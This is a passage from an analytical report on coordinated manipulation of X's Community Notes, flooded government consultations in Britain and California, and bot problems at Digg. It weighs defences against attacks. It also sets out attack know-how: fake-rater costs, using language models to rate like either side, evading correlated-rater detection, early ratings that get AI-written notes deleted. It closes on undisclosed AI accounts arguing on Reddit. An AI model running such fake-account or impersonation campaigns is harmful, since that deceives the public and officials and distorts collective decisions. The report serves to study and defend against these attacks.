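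The estimate is rough, and it is too low because it counts the ten ratings on the target note but not the ratings that gave the accounts their viewpoints. In the simulation each account cast 100 of these, and a thousand ratings at five cents apiece would add $50, more than the phones. Language models make the biggest difference to the price here, because software that reads and rates notes could cut that $50 to almost nothing. The operator would still have to get around X's lack of a public interface for submitting ratings automatically. X also requires raters' accounts to be at least six months old, so the operator would have to plan ahead or buy old accounts.

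In another respect, the estimate is too high because accounts can be reused. Ten accounts that influenced a hundred notes in a month would cost $30 in phone plans and $50 in ratings, or 80 cents a note. Whether an operator could reuse accounts this way depends on the safeguards around the core calculation, and Selvam and colleagues left those safeguards out of their simulation.

### The safeguards on X

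The most relevant safeguard is correlated-rater detection, which looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. X may drop their ratings altogether, or recalculate scores without them and see which notes change a lot. Ten accounts that cooperate once are hard to detect, but a group becomes easier to detect as it supports more targets. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Selvam and colleagues expect these measures to hinder a long campaign more than a single attack.

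Another rule requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. It stops a one-sided crowd, and it would block a note helped only by the "not helpful" quirk. It does little against fake raters spread across the scale, since they supply helpful ratings from both sides.

The paper's own contribution to X's defences is a comparison between a note's score from all ratings and its score from ratings that X requested. Most raters choose which notes to rate, and the attack depends on this. But X also asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed labelled "Needs Your Help". The software now calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, X does not display the note.

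Selvam and colleagues illustrate the principle with a sampling rate of 1%. If X counted only the ratings of a random one in a hundred eligible accounts for each note, an operator who needed ten ratings would have to control about 1,000 accounts. The phone bill would rise from $30 to $3,000 a month. Even then, a random draw would pick fewer than ten of the 1,000 accounts nearly half the time. To be 95% sure of getting ten, the operator would need about 1,600 accounts.

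With this defence, the operator's fakes must make up a noticeable share of all the people X might ask, as they would have to in a citizens' assembly chosen by lot, instead of just outnumbering the few real opponents who happened to rate the note. It also leaves everyone free to rate, so it avoids the drawbacks of the other options the researchers considered. Puzzles that screen out bots would annoy honest raters, and hiding the data would end outside scrutiny. Adding more viewpoint scales might lead the software to reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for jokes.

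The check may be less effective in practice. The 1% rate is only an illustration. The deployed version compares two scores instead of discarding the unsolicited ratings, so the operator only has to keep the gap between the scores small enough, not win over the sample. Fake accounts can also answer every request they get, while real people ignore many, so fakes would make up a larger share of the answers than of the accounts. The sample is also often small. Laprevotte examined about 23,000 notes that X had not published but that alternative rules would have, and only about one in six had three or more solicited ratings.

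The hundredfold increase is thus calculated, not measured on the deployed filter. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, the company that now runs X, and the lead author was an intern there. They deserve credit for publishing a weakness in their own product and for deploying a defence first. But they are also responsible for protecting X, and no outside test has confirmed their assurance that it is now better protected.

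Their simulation may also overstate the danger, because it holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. A real note that goes on display attracts new ratings, and honest raters may vote a bad one back down. But the researchers added ratings one at a time, choosing the most effective at each step, and a better search for combinations might need fewer. Their data end in January 2025. According to Laprevotte, X has used a second scoring model since November 2025, which publishes notes with fewer ratings after the core model has first assessed them. Neither paper tests whether coordinated accounts could manipulate this second model.

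### Silencing one side's notes

Truong and colleagues considered a more ambitious operator, who wants to keep all notes of a certain leaning off the site. They used artificial data because nobody can say for certain which real notes deserve to appear. Their main datasets had 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed across raters and notes as they are on X. They gave every note a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint, then ran X's open-source code on the ratings to see which notes it would publish.

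Even with honest raters, the software usually missed more than 40% of the helpful notes when ratings were as sparse as they are on X. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%.

The researchers then made some of the raters hostile. These raters behaved normally most of the time but marked down any helpful note that favoured the opposing side. Once they made up about 20% of all raters, the software published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while notes favouring their own side were unaffected. When the honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to which side the notes favoured, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

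The filter that drops raters who too often disagree with a note's status should in principle have caught them. In a related simulation, where hostile raters marked down helpful notes of every leaning, the filter worked well until they reached about 12% of the population. Beyond that point, there were enough of them to change the notes' statuses, so their ratings matched the outcomes and the filter no longer removed them.

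Operating on this scale, across all notes, would take far more accounts than Selvam and colleagues' ten. Five per cent of 1.3 million raters is 65,000 accounts, which would cost $195,000 a month at $3 each, and 20% would cost $780,000. (The true numbers should be lower, because many of the 1.3 million are no longer active.) But the simulated raters were scattered over all the notes. A real group can concentrate on the posts it cares about, as the X users who removed notes from Conservative posts during the 2024 British election did, and then only its share of the raters on those posts matters.

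In the simulation, the software published about 20% of the targeted notes before the attack and about 1% during it. Someone tracking publication rates by political leaning would notice that drop, but only if they knew which way each note leaned. Truong and colleagues found that the software's own estimates of leaning could be inaccurate, and they recommend an outside check.

### Speed against safety

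X could make manipulation harder by requiring more ratings before it displays a note, but notes already arrive late. de la Fuente and colleagues found a median gap of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. By then, most people who will see the post have seen it. Many posts never get a note. Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims NewsGuard examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure gives an idea of the harm further delay would do, though it is not evidence of manipulation.

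Laprevotte traces much of the delay to the penalty on helpfulness scores. Its effect is the same as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness at the start:

helpfulness score = average unexplained support × ratings / (ratings + 9)

A note whose average unexplained support is 0.5 has a score of only 0.26 after ten ratings and needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty sensibly prevents a few enthusiastic accounts from publishing a note on their own. But it also delays honest notes, which often don't receive any more ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only on the score and found that a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had.

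Laprevotte proposes publishing notes by precedent. A new note would appear once the evidence for it was at least as good as the evidence that was enough for five earlier notes. The comparison covers eight measures, including support and opposition on each side of the viewpoint scale, and the new note must match or beat each precedent on all of them. It must also withstand one additional hostile rating of maximum strength.

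Applied to 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. Raters whom X had asked for an opinion gave these extra notes favourable ratings 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the notes X published. For notes that both systems published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and an average of 9.3 hours. The average is higher because X takes a very long time to publish some notes.

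The gain in speed makes fabricated support more effective. Laprevotte simulated attacks on X's core scorer with and without the new rule. The table's last two columns add a safety margin, under which a note must still qualify after losing one or two of its strongest supporting ratings.

| | Core scorer alone | With the precedent rule | With a margin of one rating | With a margin of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
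| Extra notes published | – | 35,945 | 19,927 | 10,141 |
| Median time gained on X | – | 53 minutes | 10 minutes | 22 minutes slower |
| Unpublished notes that five accounts can promote | 4.0% | 17.7% | 11.9% | 7.0% |
| Published notes that one account can remove | 24.4% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 13.3% |

The simulation gives the fake accounts the most influence the precedent rule allows but not quite the most they could have in X's scorer, so it may be slightly unfair to the precedent rule, but the pattern is clear. The rule makes it over four times as easy for five accounts to promote a note. It also makes it much harder for one account to remove a note, since a note that loses its place under one system can keep it under the other. Each step that makes the rule safer against promotion also makes it slower and weakens its protection against removal. With a margin of two ratings, the rule is slower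 than X's existing system, and five accounts can still promote more notes than they can under that system.

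## Community Notes in use: a five-account operation and openly declared AI writers

In Laprevotte's simulation, removing a published note took far fewer accounts than promoting an unpublished one. The best-documented operation on the real platform also aimed to remove notes, and it involved five accounts. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found them working together during the 2024 British general election to keep corrections off Conservative Party posts. Indicator thinks this may be the first documented politically motivated campaign of its kind on Community Notes.

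### Five accounts and 84 posts

The group concentrated on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and by other accounts tied to the party and its candidates. Its members rated down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also submitted "No Note Needed" entries, which contributors use to tell raters that a post is not misleading. Some of these entries had identical wording. Two of the five accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. The 84 posts lost visible notes at a higher rate than usual.

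Nobody knows who ran the five accounts, or whether they were one person's sockpuppets or a brigade of five people with a shared plan. Whoever ran them failed to remove some notes. Some of their objections were also sound, and a note that is wrong or unnecessary should come down.

The higher rate of loss also does not prove that the group caused it. A prime minister's posts attract partisan raters during a campaign, who might have voted down many of the notes without any prompting. Because X publishes its code and ratings, a researcher could test this by rerunning the scoring without the five accounts and counting how many of the lost notes would have stayed up.

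Nothing in Indicator's findings points to AI. One person can manage five accounts by hand, and an operator using a language model would not have needed to reuse the same text. The case is relevant because its small scale suggests that an operator who wants to remove notes may not need a flood of accounts.

Language models would mainly help such an operator work on many targets at once and vary the accounts' wording and ratings, which would make the accounts harder for X's correlated-rater detection to spot.

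### Followers who vote on request

Most of the other documented cases are brigades of real people, in which influencers openly ask their followers to vote against a note.

De la Fuente and colleagues describe the clearest example. In 2024 an influencer with more than 100,000 followers posted that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event". After the post received a corrective note, the influencer asked followers to rate the note down. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note then disappeared. Judging by the hourly ratings, the request probably caused the removal.

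The evidence is somewhat weaker in a case that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism investigated for CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). An account called Shadow of Ezra asked the 160,000 or more subscribers of its Telegram channel to vote against a note on one of its X posts. The note stopped being shown after about 24 hours, which leaves more room for other causes. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar requests by this channel and another, but these are evidence only of attempts. The same goes for the 24 requests that the commentator Jackson Hinkle made during 2024. Half of the posts he targeted no longer have a visible note, but de la Fuente and colleagues could not establish why in each case.

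The evidence for state-backed manipulation is weaker. ActiveFence's *Hijacking Community Notes* (2025) examined 2,018 social media posts that promoted content from Pravda, a Russian propaganda network. Of these, 156 had notes, and 12% of the notes supported the propaganda. ActiveFence saw signs of coordination or deception in 58% of the supportive notes, or about eleven notes. One sign was the string "NNN", which ActiveFence took for a leftover from a template, although contributors may have been abbreviating "No Note Needed". ActiveFence also sells services for detecting such campaigns.

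Elon Musk, who owns X, said in February 2025 that "governments & legacy media" were increasingly gaming Community Notes. Fortune (2025) pointed out that he offered no evidence. De la Fuente and colleagues looked for foreign influence operations in a year of data ending in March 2025 and found no strong evidence of effective manipulation, though a successful imitation of both sides would be hard to spot.

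Notes can also fail without any manipulation. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update of the count. In fact, an automated news feed had added his votes a minute after those of some rivals. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, the disinformation researcher DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 such posts, which together had about 25 million views. X displayed none of the 51 notes that correctly rejected the claim. Most had plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed.

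DiResta attributes the deadlock to partisan distrust. If that is right, an operator who wanted to keep those corrections off the site would not have needed to act. A note's failure to appear would also be poor evidence of an attack, even when the note was accurate and the topic was political.

### AI writers and human raters

Hidden accounts are still against the rules, but X has openly invited AI to write Community Notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom work on Community Notes at X, make the case for this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. In their design, people and language models submit notes to the same pool, only people rate them, and the bridging algorithm selects which to display. They argue that trust in Community Notes comes from who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them.

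Li and colleagues also propose using the ratings to train the AI writers. One model would learn to predict how people with different viewpoints will rate a draft. The software would combine those predictions into an expected helpfulness score, and the writing model would learn to produce notes that score well. They recognise that such a writer might learn to sound neutral and well sourced without being accurate. They also worry that human writers will lose interest, notes will become bland, and raters will face more notes than they can handle.

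X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025 and labels the resulting notes as AI-generated. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the entry requirements. The operator needs a verified phone number and email address, and the writer's 50 most recent trial notes must pass automated checks for working links, abuse and quality. After that, a daily limit depends on a hit rate:

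hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes counted

A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500, the maximum. These limits prevent an operator from flooding the system through this official route with notes that raters dislike. The hit rate excludes notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. Human writers average about 1.4% on a similar calculation, because raters reject nearly as many of their notes as they approve. Of 65 accounts that began the admission process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

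### How well the AI notes do

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, evaluated the first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026. Its *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 24 active AI accounts, whose monthly output grew from 93 notes to 8,109 in February.

| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Shown on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated unhelpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
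| Still marked as needing more ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Shown, among notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |
| Unhelpful ratings that called the note unnecessary | 50.6% | 42.4% |

The AI notes also did better on political topics, where X showed 15.8% of them, compared with 5.7% of the human notes. But quality varied between accounts. For the two weakest accounts, only 31.6% and 46.2% of the notes that received a verdict were successful.

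R Street estimates that the AI writers contributed fact-checking labour worth between $577,000 and $3.4 million. This range covers every note they wrote, including the 82% that X had not shown. For the 5,673 notes that X had shown, the same hourly rate and writing times give about $104,000 to $625,000.

AI writers have a narrower task than human writers. They choose from posts that users have already flagged in some way, and they can write only about posts they consider misleading. People can write about any post, and in 17.6% of their notes they judged the post not misleading.

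The "human" column probably includes some automated notes. R Street counted an account as AI only if it had entered through the official scheme. But Indicator found that the most active contributor was tied to Web3 Antivirus, a company that uses an automated process to publish notes about cryptocurrency scams. The company's website is among the sources that R Street's "human" notes cite most often.

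For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They matched its 1,614 notes against 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The human notes did better by the simplest measure, with X showing 18.0% of them and 13.1% of the AI's. But the AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes often arrived later. The AI's notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the scoring system penalises notes with few ratings.

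Li and Bakker therefore also compared the individual ratings, which run from 0 to 1. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. They also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The AI notes seem to have a real but modest advantage, much smaller than R Street's headline figures imply.

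Both studies found that AI writers often correct posts that need no correction. Li and Bakker's writer sometimes took jokes and satire literally.

Neither study establishes that the AI notes were more accurate, because ratings measure what raters find helpful. In the Los Angeles case, an AI tool at X drafted a note that appeared to confirm the false claim, apparently because the screenshot of the vote count was genuine. The raters did not approve it, but they had not approved the 51 accurate notes either, so this is weak evidence that they can catch such mistakes.

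### What remains in human hands

The arrangement protects the final decision, because an AI writer gains no votes by writing more. But raters can approve only notes that someone has written, and many of those now come from one source. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator. Miller and colleagues report that in June a single system, X's own Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes shown. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no human-written proposal.

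The Community Writer uses the same public interface as outside developers and faces the same limits, and X has released its code. But a bias in which posts it chooses could affect half of the visible notes without any fake votes. People can still write notes on the posts it neglects, which limits the damage as long as enough of them keep doing so.

X's Community Writer also deletes some of its pending notes before raters have finished. It checks the ratings every minute and removes notes that look unlikely to succeed. It can do this after five ratings, or after three or four if the predicted outcome is certain enough. A few hostile accounts might therefore get a note deleted by rating it poorly early on, before the bridging algorithm had determined the note's status. This is an inference from the design, not a documented attack, but getting a note deleted this way would be easier than voting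 down a published one.

An AI writer with a good enough record can also see live rating totals for its own notes, split into three groups by the raters' viewpoint scores, while the public ratings appear only after 48 hours. Developers can use these totals to withdraw weak notes, but a developer who also controlled fake raters could use them to see which side's approval was still missing.

### Raters' time

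Notes now take little effort to write, but rating them still takes a person's attention. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the numbers of active raters and ratings stayed roughly flat for two years up to late 2025. R Street estimates that people spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes over the seven months it studied, assuming a minute and a half per rating. They spent about 6,900 of those hours rating notes as unnecessary.

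So far the official AI writers seem to use raters' time well. The Community Writer wrote 41% of the proposed notes in June 2026 but received only 22% of the ratings, partly because it deletes its unsuccessful notes early. Miller and colleagues calculate that 29% of the ratings on its notes went to notes that X eventually showed, compared with 17% for the best human writers.

These savings depend on the quotas and on the writer voluntarily deleting its own notes. An operator who submitted AI-written notes through ordinary accounts would avoid the rules that X applies to declared AI writers. Spreading the raters across more notes would also make manipulation easier, because manipulators would have fewer honest ratings to outweigh on each note. In June, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings.

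### Who is rating

The design depends on the raters being people. Li and colleagues recommend checking that each rating account belongs to one distinct person, preferably without identifying that person, and limiting the influence of any single account. X's phone and account-age requirements make extra accounts harder to get, but they do not show who chose a rating. A contributor with a genuine account can let a language model choose every rating, and the label for AI-written notes does not reveal this.

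R Street would relax the human-only rule and add declared AI raters to ease the shortage of raters. Several models would represent different political perspectives, and their ratings would be labeled and count for less than a person's. Notes could then be rated faster, but agreement between the models would only be a prediction that people would agree. The models might also share errors that a varied group of people would not.

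A model that predicts how each side will rate a note can help train a better AI writer, as Li and colleagues propose. An attacker could use the same kind of model to make a fake account rate hundreds of notes like a member of either side. The attack simulated by Selvam and colleagues requires this preparation. X publishes the ratings needed to train such a model.

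## Flooded public consultations in Britain and California

An operator who floods an ordinary government consultation needs to imitate only one side. Officials usually count the answers to set questions and read the comments, without looking for agreement between opposing groups, so a large volume of responses from one side can mislead them. The best-documented floods hit consultations of this kind in Britain in 2023 and in California in 2025. No one has shown that the operator used AI in either case.

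### The same three questions, 90,833 times

In October 2023 the British government asked the public about plans to ban tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 and to make vapes less attractive to children. The Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. It judged that 90,835 of them, or 76%, came from automated programs and analysed only the remaining 27,921, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

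Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later obtained data on the rejected responses through a freedom of information request and published a short study in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. All 27 boxes for written comments were empty in the rejected responses. All but two of the 90,835 answered just three questions, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the study, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). One of the three was whether the government should restrict the sale and supply of disposable vapes, and more than 99.9% of these responses opposed restrictions.

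Among accepted responses, 79.6% supported restrictions and 18% opposed them. If the rejected responses had been counted too, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions. The operator sent more than five times the roughly 17,200 opposing responses needed for a tie, assuming all 27,921 accepted respondents answered the question.

Maani and Gilmore do not identify the technology used to send these responses. Sending them did not require a language model, because a short script can submit the same ticked boxes thousands of times.

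### How the department spotted them

The department reached this conclusion because the data did not match the steps a person follows when filling in the online form by hand. It also cited the many duplicate responses sent in rapid succession from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

It has not disclosed its exact methods. It refused the researchers' first request, which was for all the responses, because of the cost. It then refused a request for only the rejected responses, citing the exemptions for national security and law enforcement. After they narrowed the request again, it released a summary table and the answers, but not the technical data, so Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification.

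The pattern of answers is good evidence of an organised effort, because tens of thousands of people are unlikely to have answered only the same three questions by chance. It is weaker evidence that no real people were involved, because a campaign website could submit a ready-made response for each visitor who clicked a button. Those responses would also be duplicates, come from few addresses and bypass the normal route through the form. Campaigns can reach this scale, and they produced 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier British consultation on plain packaging for tobacco. The department calls its identification unambiguous. The technical data may justify that description, but the public evidence is not quite strong enough to do so.

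Nobody knows who sent the responses. Maani and Gilmore consider them consistent with the tobacco industry's past use of mass submissions, but say that their data cannot establish the source or motive. According to the government's report, 64% of respondents who declared links to the tobacco industry supported restrictions on disposable vapes. This is weak evidence against the industry's involvement, because only 307 people declared such links and a covert operator would not have declared any.

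A more careful operator could have avoided most of the signs that exposed this flood by sending fewer responses, spreading them over many connections and completing the whole form. A language model would have helped by writing varied, plausible comments. Software grouped individuals' comments by similar wording, and officials read a sample from each group to decide on its theme, so thousands of such comments could have entered the government's report as themes of public opinion.

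Detecting fraud also depends on what information the convener collects. Ireland's health department ran its own vaping consultation from November 2023 to January 2024 and received 15,821 responses. It had heard that a vaping firm was offering financial incentives for submissions, and a lobbying group in the United States had publicised the consultation abroad. But the department could not identify any response as fraudulent because it had collected no identifying information, according to The Irish Times' *vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024). It took the word of everyone who ticked "resident of Ireland", so the absence of detected fraud is only weak evidence that the responses were genuine.

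### The precedent of 2017

The United States had a larger flood in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over others. Bots submitted more than a million comments from fake constituents in favour of repeal. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) reports that some used the names of dead people and others used the stolen identities of living people. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the fake comments were discovered because hundreds of thousands of them were almost the same. Language models can cheaply word every comment differently, which removes that clue.

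### Twenty thousand emails in California

The Californian case involved written messages, so AI could have made more difference there. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Board members usually see only a handful of public comments on an item, but they received more than 20,000 emails opposing this proposal. They rejected it 7 to 5.

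The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The Los Angeles Times uncovered its role through public records, in an investigation that GovTech republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, but he has not revealed who paid for the campaign.

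CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If each email came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded. Such a campaign can be genuine, with real people reading an appeal, agreeing with it and pressing "send" before the platform delivers a message in each person's name.

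The agency had doubts about these messages. Several had come from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that another thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. The shared address is not very suspicious, because a service that sends mail for its users might well work that way. The misdirected thanks show that somebody was careless with either a template or AI-generated text, but we can't tell which.

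Staff then wrote to 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether they knew about the messages. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three had no knowledge of the one sent in their name.

Five replies, three of them denials, are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false, and the agency has said that the replies are not enough to determine whether the whole batch was authentic. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share of denials could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably were not random, since people surprised by the inquiry had more reason to answer it. Some who denied sending an email may also have forgotten clicking a button on a campaign page. The denials are still serious because each suggests that someone used a resident's name without consent.

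### Was it AI?

Early coverage described the comments as AI-generated. Clevinger has since denied to the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, although he confirms that clients can use AI to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of the denial and that it made an investigation more important.

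The agency's staff examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, but did not conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The agency also pointed out that submissions are hard to verify when a hired firm automates them on behalf of individuals.

Whether the named senders agreed to the emails matters more than whether AI wrote them. A resident who asks a chatbot to polish a complaint about heating costs has still made a complaint, but a message sent in a resident's name without their knowledge is false even if a human wrote it.

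### Did the emails change the vote?

Klink said in a sponsored article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* that the emails had made "a massive difference". He and CiviClick both sell this kind of service, so their claims are also advertising. Agency insiders, who had less reason to exaggerate, told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, but they were judging other people's motives. The agency's spokeswoman could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board.

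Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so even a small influence could have been decisive. But the board was also under pressure from elsewhere:

- Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, had threatened to sue if it adopted the rules, as Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports.
- A coalition that included Southern California Gas had already succeeded in weakening and delaying the proposal, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*.
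- Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed it, by Klink's count.
- About 250 people joined the board meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents among them were worried about costs.

The board might have rejected the rules even if it had received no emails. Showing that the emails changed the outcome would require evidence of how individual members decided, and none has emerged.

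### Investigations and a new law

In February 2026, environmental and health advocates asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes a similar request that 22 state and local officials sent to Bonta and four district attorneys in March. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case that spring, and none appears to have become public since.

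The officials' request also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering when to enforce a rule on gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters urging caution came from a software company that uses AI, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for them. Ten people named as senders of comments told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent any. The regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the quarter when it campaigned on the issue, but neither organisation has explained what the money was for.

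New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has gone further than California's. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* that in October 2026 Torrez told the state's environment department he had concerns about a "substantial share" of the comments on an air permit for Project Jupiter, a planned data centre. An Albuquerque resident had complained that comments supporting the project appeared under her name without her consent. The permit was still pending, so the department could consider the findings before deciding, whereas the South Coast board had voted long before the public learned where its emails came from.

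California has changed its law instead. SB 1159, which Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February 2026, provides that AI systems are not a "person" or "member of the public" under laws on open meetings, public records, rulemaking and environmental review. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes in August of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate. The bill became law on 30 September as Chapter 863 of the Statutes of 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

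The law lets agencies disregard comments from machines, but it would have done little to resolve the South Coast case. Those emails carried people's names, and the agency struggled to find out whether those people had agreed. Defining a machine comment doesn't establish consent, and CiviClick denies that AI was involved at all. The law could also cause trouble if agencies treated every AI-assisted comment as a machine's. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) acknowledges that AI has helped people take part by drafting their comments.

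The South Coast agency is considering a secure portal for comments and a check that every sender is human. These measures would address the problem more directly, but Plummer worries that extra barriers will also discourage real residents.

### The same floods on a consensus-finding platform

Polis would have excluded the British flood, because each response answered only three questions and Polis leaves out participants who cast fewer than seven votes. The flood's operator could have fixed that by adding a few lines to the script. The rough consensus scores below assume that the fake participants voted on enough statements to appear on the map, that the genuine respondents formed two groups, each divided over restrictions as the 27,921 were, and that the fakes landed in a third group.

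| Statement | Genuine respondents only | With the flood as a third group |
|---|---|---|
| The government should restrict disposable vapes | 0.63 | below 0.001 |
| The government should not restrict disposable vapes | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The flood doesn't raise the score of its own statement, which would have won a simple count with 81%. But it sharply lowers the score of the statement that most people in both genuine groups support. Someone reading the report would conclude that the country has no common ground on vapes, and the unpopular statement would rank above the popular one. This is the blocking effect described earlier for Polis.

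Community Notes would have ignored the British accounts too, since they had no record of past ratings. With such a record, they could have blocked a note but not promoted one. In the simplified calculation used earlier, a note that ten raters on each side call helpful has a helpfulness score of 0.66. Eleven hostile ratings from accounts at −0.5 bring it just below the 0.40 needed for display. The other 90,000 accounts would not have been needed, and X's search for correlated raters could easily have detected so many accounts rating alike.

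The Californian emails are harder to translate into Polis because they were letters, not votes. A convener could have turned their arguments into statements, but would also have had to invite the senders to vote on other people's statements. That would have been useful if many of the senders were real people. Someone who signed a letter against the fees might still have supported a subsidy for poorer households that switch to electric heating, for example, and Polis could have revealed that agreement, which 20,000 objections could not show. But an operator who controlled the accounts could have voted against every compromise.

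Either way, the rules would probably have scored badly, because many people who were certainly real also opposed them. A Polis report would have shown the board a divided public instead of an almost unanimous one. The board would still have needed to know how many people in the opposing group were real to decide how much weight to give that group.

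## What detection can find: Digg, r/ChangeMyView and a test on coordinated accounts

The South Coast agency learned little about whether the emails it received were genuine by writing to the supposed senders. A platform can instead search its own data for fake participants and remove them. Detection tools now find many fakes, but they are much worse at showing that the remaining participants are real.

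### Tens of thousands of bans at Digg

Digg is a website where users post links and vote on them. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back with Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian, and it reopened to the public in January 2026. According to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, the company had expected fake accounts. It planned to combine several signs of authentic participation, and considered asking people to prove they owned a product before joining certain communities.

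Digg closed on 13 March. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that the company had used its own tools and those of outside vendors to ban tens of thousands of accounts, but that "none of it was enough" for anyone to trust the votes.

The first attackers Mezzell described were commercial spammers. Within hours of the launch, they noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so posting a link there could raise a website in the search results. Those spammers would probably ignore a consultation on housing policy because it offers no such reward, but a developer with a financial stake in the outcome might target it.

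Digg also closed for reasons other than bots. Mezzell wrote that the company had underestimated people's loyalty to the communities they already had, and Reuters reported that it had failed to find "product-market fit", meaning enough demand for what it offered. A company laying off staff has some incentive to blame something outside its control. Mezzell did not say how many of the banned accounts used AI or how many real users the site had, so how much bots contributed to the closure is unknown. Digg has since returned as an aggregator of AI news, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

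Still, the problem Mezzell described is general. The number of bans shows how many fakes a platform has caught, but not how many it has missed. Two independent detection tools would allow a rough estimate. Suppose one flags 600 accounts, the other flags 500, and 300 are on both lists. The first tool has found 60% of the accounts that the second one found, so its 600 may be about 60% of all the fakes, which would make 1,000 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. But the best fakes probably fool both tools, which would make the estimate too low.

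### Thirty-four accounts on Reddit

Digg's team knew it had a problem. But in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, AI accounts argued with people for four months and no one in the discussions objected.

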